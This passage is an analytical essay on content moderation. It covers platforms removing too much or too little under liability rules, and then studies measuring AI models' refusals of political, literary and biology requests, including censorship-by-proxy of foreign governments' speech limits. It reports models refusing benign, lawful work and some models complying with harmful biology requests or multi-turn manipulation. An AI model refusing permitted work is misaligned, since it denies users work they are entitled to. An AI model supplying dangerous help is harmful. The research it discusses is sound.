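A legislature could also penalise wrongful removals. If removing a lawful post costs the service *W*, the threshold rises to (*v* + *W*)/(*L* + *W*). With *W* at $100, that is about 9.2 per cent, so a service that cannot tell the complaints apart now keeps all 1,000 posts. This doesn't help the victims of the 50 unlawful posts, but it gives the service a good reason to identify them. Keeping everything would lose it $49,000, while using a lawyer who made no mistakes would leave it $950 ahead before fees, so it could pay almost $50 per complaint for that review. Penalties for both kinds of mistake thus make careful review worth paying for, while liability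 for unlawful posts alone does not.

### Seven flawed notices in India

In *Intermediary Liability in India*, Dara (2011) tested whether liability makes online services remove too much by sending flawed complaints to seven prominent companies. This was before *Shreya Singhal*, when a private complaint could still end a company's safe harbour and the rules gave the company 36 hours to act. Six of the seven removed what he had complained about, and some removed much more.

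After Dara complained about a reader's comment in favour of legalising gambling on sport, one news site deleted it and the seven comments below it, including one that argued the opposite. A search engine replied that the rules did not apply to search engines, but still removed three whole websites, each with more than 2,000 pages. One of the three published only papers on the mathematics of gambling.

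What the companies kept fits the formula too. Dara also complained about the news site's own article on gambling, and the site answered that the article was "in no way illegal" and left it up. The one company that refused outright was a shopping site. He had told it that a brand of nappies harmed children by giving them rashes, and its lawyers called this frivolous and threatened him with legal action. A shop's merchandise and a newspaper's own article are worth more to their owners than a stranger's comment. (The article is an imperfect comparison, as Dara recognises, because the takedown rules never covered a site's own material.)

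Seven companies are too few to give a rate, and Dara did not choose them at random. Two of the results may count as only one, since one search engine may have been showing another's results. Two of the three gambling sites may have been illegal. For comparison, Dara sent no valid complaints and none without a legal threat, so a news site may have deleted a few comments simply to get rid of a nuisance. Still, judging by the replies, it seems unlikely that anyone had weighed the law.

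### Copyright notices in the United States

American copyright law gives online services an especially strong incentive to remove too much. A court can award up to $150,000 for each infringed work, while someone who sends an abusive notice owes only the losses that the other side can prove. For *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) surveyed and interviewed nearly three dozen online services and senders of notices. Four of the services took down everything they were asked to. Another, which had a review board for borderline cases, described rejecting a notice as "betting the company".

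But most of the services still had people read the notices, and some rejected bad ones. Those that did tended to have loyal users and a manageable number of notices. Several said they depended on their users' goodwill, so a post could be worth more to them than the advertising beside it.

Few users contested the notices. Only one respondent received more than a handful of counter-notices a year, and some services that handled thousands of notices received none. One service said users were afraid of the threatening language in the notices.

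*The rise of the robo notice* (Karaganis and Urban, 2015) describes a random sample of 1,800 removal requests from 2013, drawn from 108 million sent over six months, mostly to Google's web search. Nearly 30 per cent of the sampled requests were of questionable validity. In one out of 25, the page did not match the work the sender said it had copied.

For Google's image search, 70 per cent of removal requests were questionable. One woman had sent 53 per cent of all the requests, and hers were probably all invalid. If so, a little over a third of the other requests were questionable.

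These percentages measure how many requests were questionable, not how many removals were wrongful. Some notices only failed to identify the work clearly, and the page may still have infringed copyright. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* rightly objects that newspapers applied the 30 per cent figure to all takedown requests, although the sample came mostly from Google. Google helped fund the research, but Urban and colleagues say the company neither directed it nor reviewed the results before publication.

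### Germany's network enforcement law

Germany's 2017 network enforcement law, the NetzDG, required large social networks to examine users' complaints and delete illegal posts, within 24 hours if possible, as *Reading between the lines and the numbers* explains. A network that systematically failed to do so risked a fine of up to €50 million.

The networks turned down most complaints, although critics had expected mass deletion. According to CEPS and the Counter Extremism Project's *Germany's NetzDG*, removal rates ranged from 21.2 per cent at Facebook to 10.8 per cent at Twitter, and the law had not led platforms to remove posts before assessing them. This may be because the law was worded to fine networks for systemic failure. A single wrong decision to keep a post therefore cost a network almost nothing, and *L* was much smaller than the headline figure.

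Many removals can be wrong even when the removal rate is low. If Twitter removed 11 per cent of the posts and only 5 per cent were illegal, more than half of its removals were wrong. According to a parliamentary paper by the FDP-Bundestagsfraktion (2021), the liberal group in the German parliament, the justice ministry's evaluation called systematic over-removal mere speculation as long as nobody had reviewed the content. The government reported that it saw no signs of over-removal, but nobody had done such a review, so its conclusion was not much better founded.

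The Future of Free Speech's *Preventing “Torrents of Hate” or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (2024) examined the content of deleted comments. In June and July 2023, researchers monitored 60 large Facebook pages and YouTube channels belonging to politicians and news media in Germany, France and Sweden, for two weeks in each country. They checked every eight to ten minutes for comments that had disappeared, and found that 43,497 of 1,276,731 had. Experts in each country's law then assessed random samples of the deleted comments.

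| | Comments deleted | Share of deleted comments that were legal |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, Facebook | 0.58% | 99.7% |
| Germany, YouTube | 11.46% | 98.9% |
| France, Facebook | 1.19% | 92.1% |
| France, YouTube | 7.23% | 87.5% |
| Sweden, Facebook | 0.46% | 94.6% |
| Sweden, YouTube | 4.07% | 94.6% |

The think tank's data cannot support its conclusion that over-removal may be a bigger problem than under-removal, because the lawyers did not review the comments that stayed up. If nearly all comments are legal, nearly all comments deleted at random would be legal too.

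The researchers also could not tell whether the platform, the page owner or the commenter had deleted a comment. On average, more than 56 per cent of the deleted comments were ordinary opinions. In one, a Swedish woman complained that she had to give birth with no pain relief except nitrous oxide. Facebook may have removed the comment, or she may have deleted it herself. The legal comments also included spam, such as an offer of an €850,000 donation to anyone who sent a private message, and few people would object to its removal.

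The Future of Free Speech suggests that fear of NetzDG fines could explain why Germany had the highest share of legal comments among those that disappeared, although on Facebook a smaller share of comments disappeared in Germany than in France. More of the French comments may also have been illegal, because the sample included angry arguments about riots after police killed a 17-year-old, and France makes it a crime to defame various public officials.

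Complaints may not be the main reason posts are removed. Between April and September 2023, Meta itself found between 88.8 and 94.8 per cent of the content it acted on, according to figures cited by The Future of Free Speech. A company's own rules can matter as much as the law. Section 230 did not change during 2025, but Meta says in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that its enforcement mistakes in the United States fell that year, after it decided to allow more speech.

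### X's compliance in India

In its appeal against the Karnataka ruling, X said it had received 29,118 removal requests from the Indian government between January and June 2025 and complied with 26,641 of them, or 91.49 per cent (Thyagarajan, in *Complied with 91% of 29,118 takedown requests*). X gave these figures to rebut the judge's finding that the company meant to disregard Indian law. Someone who distrusts the Indian system might take them as proof that X deletes whatever officials dislike.

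Outsiders don't know how many of the officials' requests were justified, so they can't use X's response to prove that it removed too much or too little. If officials were right about 95 per cent of the posts, X left up at least 1,000 unlawful ones, but if they were right about half, it removed at least 12,000 lawful ones.

The total also mixes different kinds of demand. *Centre issued 62 takedown orders in April, May* (Sharma, 2025) reports that the government issued 62 emergency blocking orders in those months, covering 12,000 web addresses and 10,500 accounts. The orders came around the time of India's strikes on Pakistan after a terrorist attack in Kashmir. A company that disobeys a blocking order faces a penalty for that alone, so its compliance is little evidence of whether the threat to its safe harbour makes it too cautious. The Wire's *X Asked to Take Down 1400 Posts*, citing court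 filings seen by Reuters, reports that officials ordered X to remove only about 1,400 posts or accounts between March 2024 and June 2025. The two totals evidently count different things.

X also defines compliance broadly. It explains on its transparency site that its compliance rate combines posts withheld, accounts withheld and action under its own terms of service. X might have removed some of those posts without any request.

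Some of the demands look wrong. X told the court that police forces and the railways ministry had targeted news reports, parody and lawful criticism of officials. X says that on 3 July 2025, just after the period it reported on, the government ordered it to block 2,355 accounts, including two belonging to Reuters, within an hour. According to Dawn (2025), many of the accounts were back within hours, and the government denied any role. If X is right, the government made the mistake, and changing the rules on private complaints would not have prevented it.

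### Unlawful material left up

The formula also predicts that a service will keep unlawful material if it earns enough from it, and Meta's advertising provides good evidence of this. According to internal documents described by Horwitz and Tham of Reuters, Meta estimated in December 2024 that it was showing users 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day. It earned about $7 billion a year from them. Meta banned advertisers only if its software estimated the probability of fraud to be at least 95 per cent.

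In the formula, a threshold of 95 per cent means that *v* is almost as large as *L*. Meta's own estimates are consistent with this. It expected penalties of up to $1 billion, but earned $3.5 billion every six months from the scam advertisements that carried the most legal risk, according to a copy of the Reuters report at TribLive. One document described this revenue as almost certainly greater than the cost of any settlement with regulators.

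Meta's threshold for banning advertisers is partly defensible, because banning a business is more drastic than deleting a comment and should require more certainty. Meta charged suspected scammers below that threshold higher prices, which a spokesman said was meant to make them lose advertising auctions. In tests, reports of scams fell and revenue dropped slightly, according to PPC Land's *Meta charged suspected fraudsters premium rates while earning billions from scam ads*. But Meta still sold ads to businesses it thought were probably scammers.

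In August 2025, X took no action on 31 complaints about child sexual exploitation. The posts can hardly have been valuable to the company, so neglect is a more likely explanation than profit. A fine would give X a reason to hire more people to read complaints.

The same company can therefore remove too much and too little at once. Raising *L* for everything would probably reduce the scam advertisements, but it would also lead the company to remove many lawful comments that earn it almost nothing. To reduce the scams without losing those comments, a legislature could raise liability for paid advertising alone.

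### The missing data

To measure over-removal, researchers need a random sample of the posts that people complained about, including those the service kept. Lawyers who did not know what the service decided would judge whether each post was legal. Researchers could then count how many lawful posts the service removed and how many unlawful ones it left up. The service would also have to disclose who removed each post, and whether it applied the law or its own rules.

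Showing that liability caused the mistakes is harder. Researchers could compare networks just large enough for the NetzDG to apply with those just below that size, or compare the same service before and after a change in the law. They could also repeat Dara's test on a larger scale, sending sound complaints as well as flawed ones and mentioning liability in only some of them.

The EU's Digital Services Act provides some of this information. Platforms other than the smallest must send their reasons for each removal to a public database, which distinguishes illegal content from breaches of a platform's terms. But the database does not contain the posts, so outsiders cannot check whether the reasons were good. The outside dispute bodies see the posts, but only in cases that someone appealed, so the share of decisions they overturn is a poor guide to ordinary removals. Researchers who use the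 Act to request data from the largest platforms should ask for a random sample of removals with the posts included.

In a study of web blocking in India, *India's Crude Internet Censorship Regime*, Saini (2026) found that many of the blocked domains were malicious and that blocking them was arguably in the public interest. But without disclosure, nobody can tell these blocks from overreach. According to Meta's *Content Restrictions*, Meta tells users in most countries which authority requested a restriction, but India is one of the exceptions, mainly because of legal obligations and regulatory considerations.

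## Whether models refuse too much or too little

Researchers can count wrongful refusals more easily than wrongful removals, because they can write the requests themselves and read every answer. They still have to decide which refusals were wrong, and the count depends heavily on the standard they choose.

### Too much by what standard?

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a Facebook post arguing that Covid-19 leaked from a laboratory in China. Most democracies have no law against such a post, so by a legal standard, refusing to write it is over-refusal. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues use human rights norms instead. They accept that a model asked whether the virus leaked may just give the most reliable information, but they want any refusal to write the post to meet the tests of legality, legitimate aim and necessity. Anthropic's usage policy forbids false or misleading information about health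 and science, so under that policy the refusal might be correct, depending on whether one believes the virus leaked from a laboratory.

Many developers' policies are too vague to judge refusals against. When Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues read them in 2025, OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba banned disinformation without defining it, and DeepSeek banned content that was "offensive" or "vulgar". xAI had no policy on hate speech or disinformation, so any refusal by Grok on either ground would have been excessive by xAI's own standard.

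Whether a refusal counts as correct also depends on the standard used. Reflection's *BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT* (2026) describes safety tests of Beam, the company's first open-weight model. Reflection classes pornography as harmful because it considers such content inappropriate for a general-purpose assistant. Beam refused or redirected 96 per cent of the requests about adult sexual content that Reflection classed as harmful, and Reflection counts all of these responses as correct. Anyone who thinks adults should be able to get an explicit story about invented characters would count some of them as over-refusals.

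### Contested political requests

The Future of Free Speech, the think tank of Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, first tested chatbots with controversial but lawful requests in February 2024. Anthropic's model refused 64 per cent of them, Google's 54 per cent and OpenAI's 29 per cent. In April 2025 the researchers reported that some newer models were more open. Their larger comparison of eight models ran from 26 August to 10 September 2025.

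The researchers sent 64 requests to each model's API. Of these, 24 asked for the arguments on one side of a dispute, and 40 asked for a Facebook post promoting one side. The subjects included reparations for racism in the United States, transgender athletes, the status of Taiwan and whether Jair Bolsonaro should be in jail. The researchers left out anything illegal or likely to create legal liability. They counted a reply as a refusal if the model declined or contradicted the request, but not if it did what they asked and added counterarguments.

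| Developer and model | Arguments refused | Facebook posts refused | All refused | All refused, February 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Qwen3 | 25% | 60% | 47% | – |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 42% | 27% | 64% |
| DeepSeek, V3.1 | 21% | 20% | 20% | – |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 0% | 32% | 20% | 29% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 15% | 9% | 54% |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 0% | 7% | 5% | – |
| Mistral AI, Medium 3.1 | 0% | 7% | 5% | – |
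| xAI, Grok 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | – |

Only the two Chinese models refused to give arguments, and always on subjects that are sensitive in China. Claude and GPT-5 supplied every argument but refused many of the posts. Refusing the posts withholds very little from a user who wants to express one opinion, because they can paste the arguments into Facebook. It makes more sense as a precaution against people who want thousands of posts, although nobody can identify them from a single request.

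Refusals have fallen sharply since 2024, especially for Claude, which refused every request for a Facebook post that year. The exact size of the fall is uncertain because the researchers also expanded the set of requests. They sent each request only once, in English, and agreed on the subjects among themselves. The gap between Google's model and Meta's is three answers out of 64. The researchers also tried 12 of the requests on each model's chat page and found no significant difference from the API.

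In a companion chapter published by The Future of Free Speech (2025), Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro of Princeton University avoided hand-picking subjects by using software to turn news headlines into questions of opinion. They asked models to answer each question both ways and to write social media posts for both sides. No model refused outright. But when asked for a post answering "no", OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models wrote one answering "yes" 22 per cent of the time. When asked for a "yes" post, OpenAI's model wrote a "no" post 11 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's did so 13 per cent of the time.

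Those posts look like soft refusals. Some may be mistakes, by the models or by GPT-4o, which judged the side each post took. A model that tends to go along with the wording of a question would also get more of the "no" posts wrong. Mistakes are less likely to explain the pattern by subject. OpenAI's model was reluctant to argue against free speech, and DeepSeek's was reluctant to claim that China destabilises the Middle East.

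### Social issues and restricted books

Models refuse less when the request takes no side. Dai and colleagues asked models to repeat Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues, most of them taken from the research topics of the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Refusal rates ranged from 1.2 to 3.9 per cent across models. GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic, as OpenAI had said it would.

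Dai and colleagues also repeat their test at regular intervals, which lets them detect changes that companies haven't announced. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing many more texts about Israel, so a refusal rate measured only in July would soon have been wrong.

In *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books*, Yu, Knox and Wang (2026) examined how models discuss books that Americans have tried to remove from schools and libraries. They matched 200 such books from the American Library Association's records by genre and period with 200 books that had no recorded challenge. They then asked six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, 17 questions about each book. Of the 40,800 answers, 30 were refusals, or 0.07 per cent.

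Warnings such as "mature content" were 8 to 15 percentage points more common in answers about the restricted books than in answers about the other group. Yu and colleagues conclude that content policy has shifted from refusal to warnings, but they tested one set of models at one time, so they cannot show that earlier models refused more.

A warning is much milder than a refusal because the user still gets the answer. It may also be accurate. The researchers estimate that about 65 per cent of the restricted books contain sexual content, against 5 per cent of the others. They detected warnings by searching for key phrases, and the largest gap, 19 points, came from the question of why the book had been challenged. A correct answer to that question would often have to mention explicit content. Still, the models mentioned sexual content in 78 to 97 per cent of answers about restricted books, which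 is higher than the estimated share of those books that contain it, and a parent who keeps reading that a novel is "explicit" may not borrow it.

### Harmless biology

Biologists use language models to run chains of protein-design software, and a single refusal can stop the whole chain. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on such work in May 2026. They wrote 47 tasks, each in three versions with different target proteins. One task was to design a protein that binds to the target. The target was the human protein EGFR in the benign version, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium in the borderline version, and a bacterial toxin on a US government list of dangerous agents in the "dual-use" version. The researchers sent every request five times, and other AI models classified most of the replies.

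Overall, models refused 20.0 per cent of the benign requests, 33.6 per cent of the borderline ones and 41.8 per cent of the dual-use ones. Hardly any model was close to the 20 per cent average. Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each refused more than half of the benign requests, three other Claude models refused about a third, and the remaining 13 refused 6 per cent or fewer. A panel with fewer than four Claude models would have produced a lower average. (The paper also defines a strict refusal in two slightly different ways, so differences of a point or two mean little.)

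The table shows nine of the models. Its last column gives their results on 15 further requests, which explicitly asked for help making something more harmful and had no medical or defensive purpose.

| Model | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | Explicitly harmful refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
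| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3% | 42.1% | 10.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Weidener and colleagues argue that refusal rates misrank models because a model can score highly by refusing everything. They prefer Youden's *J*, here the share of dual-use requests a model refuses minus the share of benign ones. A model that separates the two perfectly scores 1, and one that refuses both equally often scores 0. Kimi K2.6 has the highest refusal rate but scores 0.038 because it barely distinguishes a human protein from a toxin. Grok 4.20 scores highest, at 0.787, although it ranks seventh by refusal rate. Claude's score fell from 0.671 for Opus 4.5, which already refused every dual-use request, to 0.234 for Opus 4.7, which refused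 far more benign ones.

This measure is better than a refusal rate, but it counts the dual-use requests as ones a model should refuse. Those requests had a legitimate research setting, and a scientist working on an antidote to the toxin would want an answer. If only the 15 explicitly harmful requests are counted this way, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rises from 0.132 to 0.922 and its rank from eighth to second. Gemini's rating therefore depends on a judgment that can't be made by formula about whether it should help with research on dangerous organisms.

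Only Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused at least 95 per cent of the explicitly harmful requests and at most 5 per cent of the benign ones, and so would meet China's 2024 limits.

The results describe the services biologists buy, not only the models. In a follow-up test, the vast majority of Claude's refusals came from a filter in Anthropic's API. Changing the system prompt had little effect on Claude's results but could greatly change other companies' results.

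### How one model can refuse both 2.6 and 91.5 per cent

Reflection also measured refusals in ordinary use by sending 100,000 English messages to Beam and 12 other open-weight models. The messages were a random sample from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The models refused between 1.7 and 4.3 per cent of the messages. Beam refused 2.3 per cent and redirected a further 1.1 per cent. Some of these refusals were probably right, because the sample may still have contained harmful requests even though WildChat's creators had removed toxic ones.

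Kimi K2.6, which was in both studies, refused 2.6 per cent of the ordinary messages and 91.5 per cent of the benign protein-design requests. The two figures are compatible because few people ask chatbots to design proteins. If one message in 1,000 is about protein design, and a model refuses 90 per cent of those and 2 per cent of everything else, its overall refusal rate is 2.09 per cent. Even if the model refused every protein-design request, its refusal rate in a sample of ordinary messages would hardly change.

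Beam had the same problem to a lesser degree. Reflection wrote a separate test on sensitive subjects such as weapons, self-harm, fraud and privacy, and human annotators marked each request as harmless or harmful. Beam complied with 87.7 per cent of the clearly harmless requests and 70.8 per cent of those in a grey area that Reflection still considered harmless. Most users will seldom notice these failures, but a nurse or a security researcher may run into them every day.

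### Harmful requests that models answer

Models also answer requests they should refuse, as Grok did with the photographs of women on X. In RefusalBench, Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B each refused explicitly harmful biology requests only once in 75 attempts. Their near-perfect record on benign requests doesn't show that they can distinguish benign requests from harmful ones, since they refused almost nothing.

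The 75 attempts do not show how dangerous the answers were. A program searched the start of each reply for typical refusal phrases, so it could miss an evasive answer. The researchers also did not check whether the instructions would have worked. Weidener and colleagues are similarly cautious about the nine models that often gave partial help with dual-use requests, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did so 64.3 per cent of the time. Some of these replies may have contained a usable protocol with a disclaimer, and others only safe background, which is arguably what a good model should provide.

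Reflection's test covers more subjects. Beam refused or redirected 88.9 per cent of the harmful requests, the highest rate among the open-weight models in the comparison. DeepSeek V4 Flash refused or redirected 24.4 per cent of those about biological weapons and 35.6 per cent of those about violence. Even Beam failed on about 13 per cent of harmful requests about suicide and self-harm. The scoring was strict, since an answer that left out the dangerous details still counted as a failure. In about half of the conversations, the user was trying to get round the model's safety training. Reflection also designed the test and used it while training Beam, which may partly explain Beam's higher score.

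Kimi K2.6 refused all the explicitly harmful biology requests in RefusalBench, but refused or redirected only 52.4 per cent of Reflection's harmful requests about biological weapons. Reflection's users were often more devious, and the public API used for RefusalBench may have added its own filter. A developer or regulator who had seen only one of these results would have badly misjudged the model.

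A user's persistence also affects whether a model refuses. Reflection gave models tools for a job and had an AI play a user who began with a legitimate task, then worked towards a harmful one over as many as 15 turns. Beam went along with the harmful aim in 14.5 per cent of these trials, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B in 47.0 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 52.7 per cent. When Reflection instead presented Beam with a single unsafe decision in the middle of a job, Beam never complied. Most of the tests described here use one request at a time, so they probably understate how often a determined user succeeds.

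### Liability, reputation, danger or error

In theory, the incentives that lead a social network to delete lawful posts should also lead a developer to refuse harmless requests. None of these studies tests this, and other explanations fit several of their results better.

Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues chose requests that carried no legal liability, yet the eight models refused about 17 per cent of them. Companies' concern for their reputation is a simpler explanation for these refusals than legal caution, though company lawyers may be more nervous than free speech researchers. A newspaper can embarrass OpenAI with a post that GPT-5 wrote about transgender athletes, even if nobody could sue over it.

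The biology results vary too much for liability alone to explain them. American developers face broadly the same laws, but Amazon's Nova Pro refused none of the benign requests and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6 per cent. Weidener and colleagues found no significant difference between American and Asian models, but they tested so few models that they could have detected only a large difference.

Real danger explains more of the pattern in biology. The Claude models refused 10.1 per cent of benign requests to predict a protein's structure and 83.6 per cent of those to design an enzyme, which is closer to making something. Weidener and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists in their own specialities. If one successful request could start an epidemic, a developer can reasonably tolerate many false alarms. The additional refusals by Opus 4.7 are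 harder to defend, because the model caught no more dual-use requests than before. Anthropic could reply that a broader filter is harder to fool with a disguised request, but RefusalBench did not test this.

Some refusals are plainly errors. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9 per cent of benign requests but only 51.9 per cent of borderline ones, and neither a lawyer nor a biosecurity expert would want a model to be more willing to work on dangerous bacteria than on human proteins. More direct evidence comes from Reflection, which enlarged the model used for Beam's safety training from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters while keeping the data and method fixed. Over-refusal fell by 48.7 per cent, while correct handling of harmful requests fell by only 3.1 per cent. The larger model was apparently better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones, and the improvement required no change in Reflection's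 legal position.

Liability could still influence refusals through training. In one stage of training Beam's safety teacher, the model from which Beam learned its safety behaviour, Reflection used five harmful requests for every harmless one. During that stage, the teacher became better at refusing harmful requests and worse at helping with harmless ones. A company that feared lawsuits could choose an even higher proportion of harmful requests, and the resulting needless refusals would look like errors to outsiders.

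On current evidence, error and real danger explain most of the over-refusal in biology, and concern about reputation is the most likely reason models refuse political posts. Liability may matter more for medical advice or accusations against named people, but these studies hardly cover either.

Researchers could separate the causes of refusals by writing pairs of harmless requests that differ in one respect. To test the effect of liability, they could ask for summaries of the same kind of proven misconduct by a living politician and by a dead one. The dead generally cannot sue for defamation in America or England, while the danger and the embarrassment to the company are about equal in both cases. To test the effect of danger, they could compare requests that carry similar legal risk but whose answers, as rated by experts, would help an attacker to different degrees. To test the effect of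 reputation, they could compare requests for a blunt and a polite statement of the same lawful opinion. They would also reword every request without changing its meaning, because a refusal that disappears when the wording changes is probably an error.

They should then repeat the whole set before and after a court or legislature changes developers' liability for one subject in one country. If fear of liability causes over-refusal, models should start refusing lawful requests on that subject more often, but not on others. The increase might appear only in that country, but a developer might also change its model everywhere, so comparing subjects matters more than comparing countries. Dai and colleagues already run the same questions repeatedly, and could supply the measurements from before the change if they added requests about medicine and living people now.

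## Whether refusals spread government restrictions across borders

In March 2026, researchers working from Australia asked Google's Gemini 3 Pro for a flyer criticising the King of Thailand. The model refused, and its reply mentioned lèse-majesté laws, which make it a crime to insult royalty. Such a flyer is legal in Australia, and no court had considered it.

The Oversight Board, a group of experts that reviews Meta's decisions about posts, published *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* in July 2026. The paper warns of "censorship-by-proxy", in which a model applies one government's limits on speech to people in other countries.

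### Flyers and limericks about ten governments

The Board tested ten models from six companies. It chose five places that actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no laws against it or hardly enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). In each place it picked four targets, such as a named leader or the government as a whole. It asked each model five times for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about each target.

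Models refused 34 per cent of these requests about the restrictive places and 14 per cent of those about the permissive ones. After adjusting for differences between models, places and targets, the odds of a refusal were 8.63 times as high for the restrictive places. The plausible range is 2.75 to 27.1, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain. The table shows eight of the ten models.

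| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 refused about a quarter of the requests in both groups, which looks like a general reluctance to write political material. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes cited a general rule that it did not follow. When it declined to make a flyer against Turkey's president, it wrote that the refusal applied to "any political figure, regardless of country", but it made all five flyers requested against Donald Trump.

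The Board also asked for opinions, for example on whether a leader had done a good job. Models refused 41 per cent of these requests for both the permissive and the restrictive places. They also refused requests to justify or satirise violence 94 per cent of the time for the permissive places and 92 per cent for the restrictive ones. So the models were not simply avoiding certain countries. Llama 4 Maverick never recommended supporting a restrictive government and nearly always cited human rights in its written reasoning, but it refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping.

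The main result rests on two English prompts about places that the Board picked by hand. The Board concludes that models might be less likely to help demonstrators in Brisbane who object to events in China. But the flyer prompt began "There is a protest in", followed by the name of the place, and did not mention Australia, so that wording could reasonably describe a user in Beijing. The limerick prompt mentioned no protest, and most models refused it less often.

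Meta funds the Board through an irrevocable trust with separate trustees, and it also made Llama 4 Maverick, one of the models tested. The Board says that Meta had no role in the research and that an outside firm reviewed it. The results do not suggest favouritism, since Llama had one of the widest gaps.

### Why the refusals do not reveal their cause

The Oversight Board looked only at what the models wrote, and the same refusal could have several causes. A model trained on many news reports about Thais jailed for insulting the king may link any criticism of him with crime. Reviewers who reward caution in later training could teach a model to refuse flyers for places where the police arrest protesters, even if nobody discussed Thailand. A company might have chosen to block the flyer to avoid trouble with the government of a country where it sells its products. Or an official might have asked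 for the restriction, publicly or in private.

All of these would produce more refusals about Thailand than about Britain. The Board suspects that training data explains some of the weaker differences and that later training explains the more consistent ones. Nicolas Suzor, a Board member who helped lead the study, writes in *An Export We Don't Want* that inadequate due diligence could explain many of the effects without any deliberate censorship.

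Taiwan shows that speech laws cannot be the whole explanation. It protects political speech well, but it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places, above one of the restrictive countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5 per cent of the requests about Taiwan and 7.5 per cent of those about the other permissive places. Perhaps models have learned that Taiwan is a delicate subject because China claims it. (The Board's figures for Taiwan need some caution. They include a 25 per cent refusal rate for Gemini 3 Flash, although the Board also reports that this model refused none of the requests for flyers and limericks.)

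In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate safety from censorship. They replaced politically sensitive requests with a mild question about whether the model could discuss the topic, and counted a refusal to answer it as censorship. This is a sensible way to find subjects a model avoids, but it cannot show who wanted them avoided.

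### Models made in China

The case that governments influence refusals is strongest for Chinese models, because Chinese law requires their developers to restrict political content. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, *PNAS Nexus*, 2026) tested four Chinese and five American models, some in 2023 and the rest in 2025, on 145 questions about Chinese politics. The questions came from events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. The study asked each question 100 times.

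When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent, DeepSeek about 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. No American model refused more than 2.8 per cent. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

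Pan and Xu then checked other explanations. Models refused less when asked in English, but the difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models, which suggests that Chinese-language training text was not the main cause. The gap also shrank considerably on 30 less sensitive questions, where Chinese models should still have done badly if they were just weaker or built for different customers. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study released before China's rules took effect in August 2023, refused least, although its academic origins may be the reason.

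Pan and Xu say that their findings do not prove that regulation caused the refusals. But China's internet regulator has reported that companies improved their blocking of politically sensitive content during a campaign it ran in 2025, which makes it harder to believe that regulation played no part. The law does not make all Chinese models alike, however. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) found that Chinese models aimed at users in China differed from those aimed at users abroad.

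A foreign company that builds a product on a Chinese model may unknowingly pass on Chinese government restrictions, sometimes on unexpected topics. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

### The same request in another city

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and set each one in Chinese cities, cities in a foreign democracy and invented cities, changing almost nothing else to isolate the effect of the country. Four Chinese models refused 86.1 per cent of the requests about China, 24.0 per cent of those about the foreign country and 28.5 per cent of those about the invented places. Kimi, for example, produced a plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city but would not do the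 same for Chinese cities.

The American models in the test were GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They refused 22.9 per cent of the requests about China, none of those about the foreign country and 0.3 per cent of those about the invented places. China has blocked ChatGPT since 2023, so OpenAI at least is not relying on Beijing's approval to offer it there.

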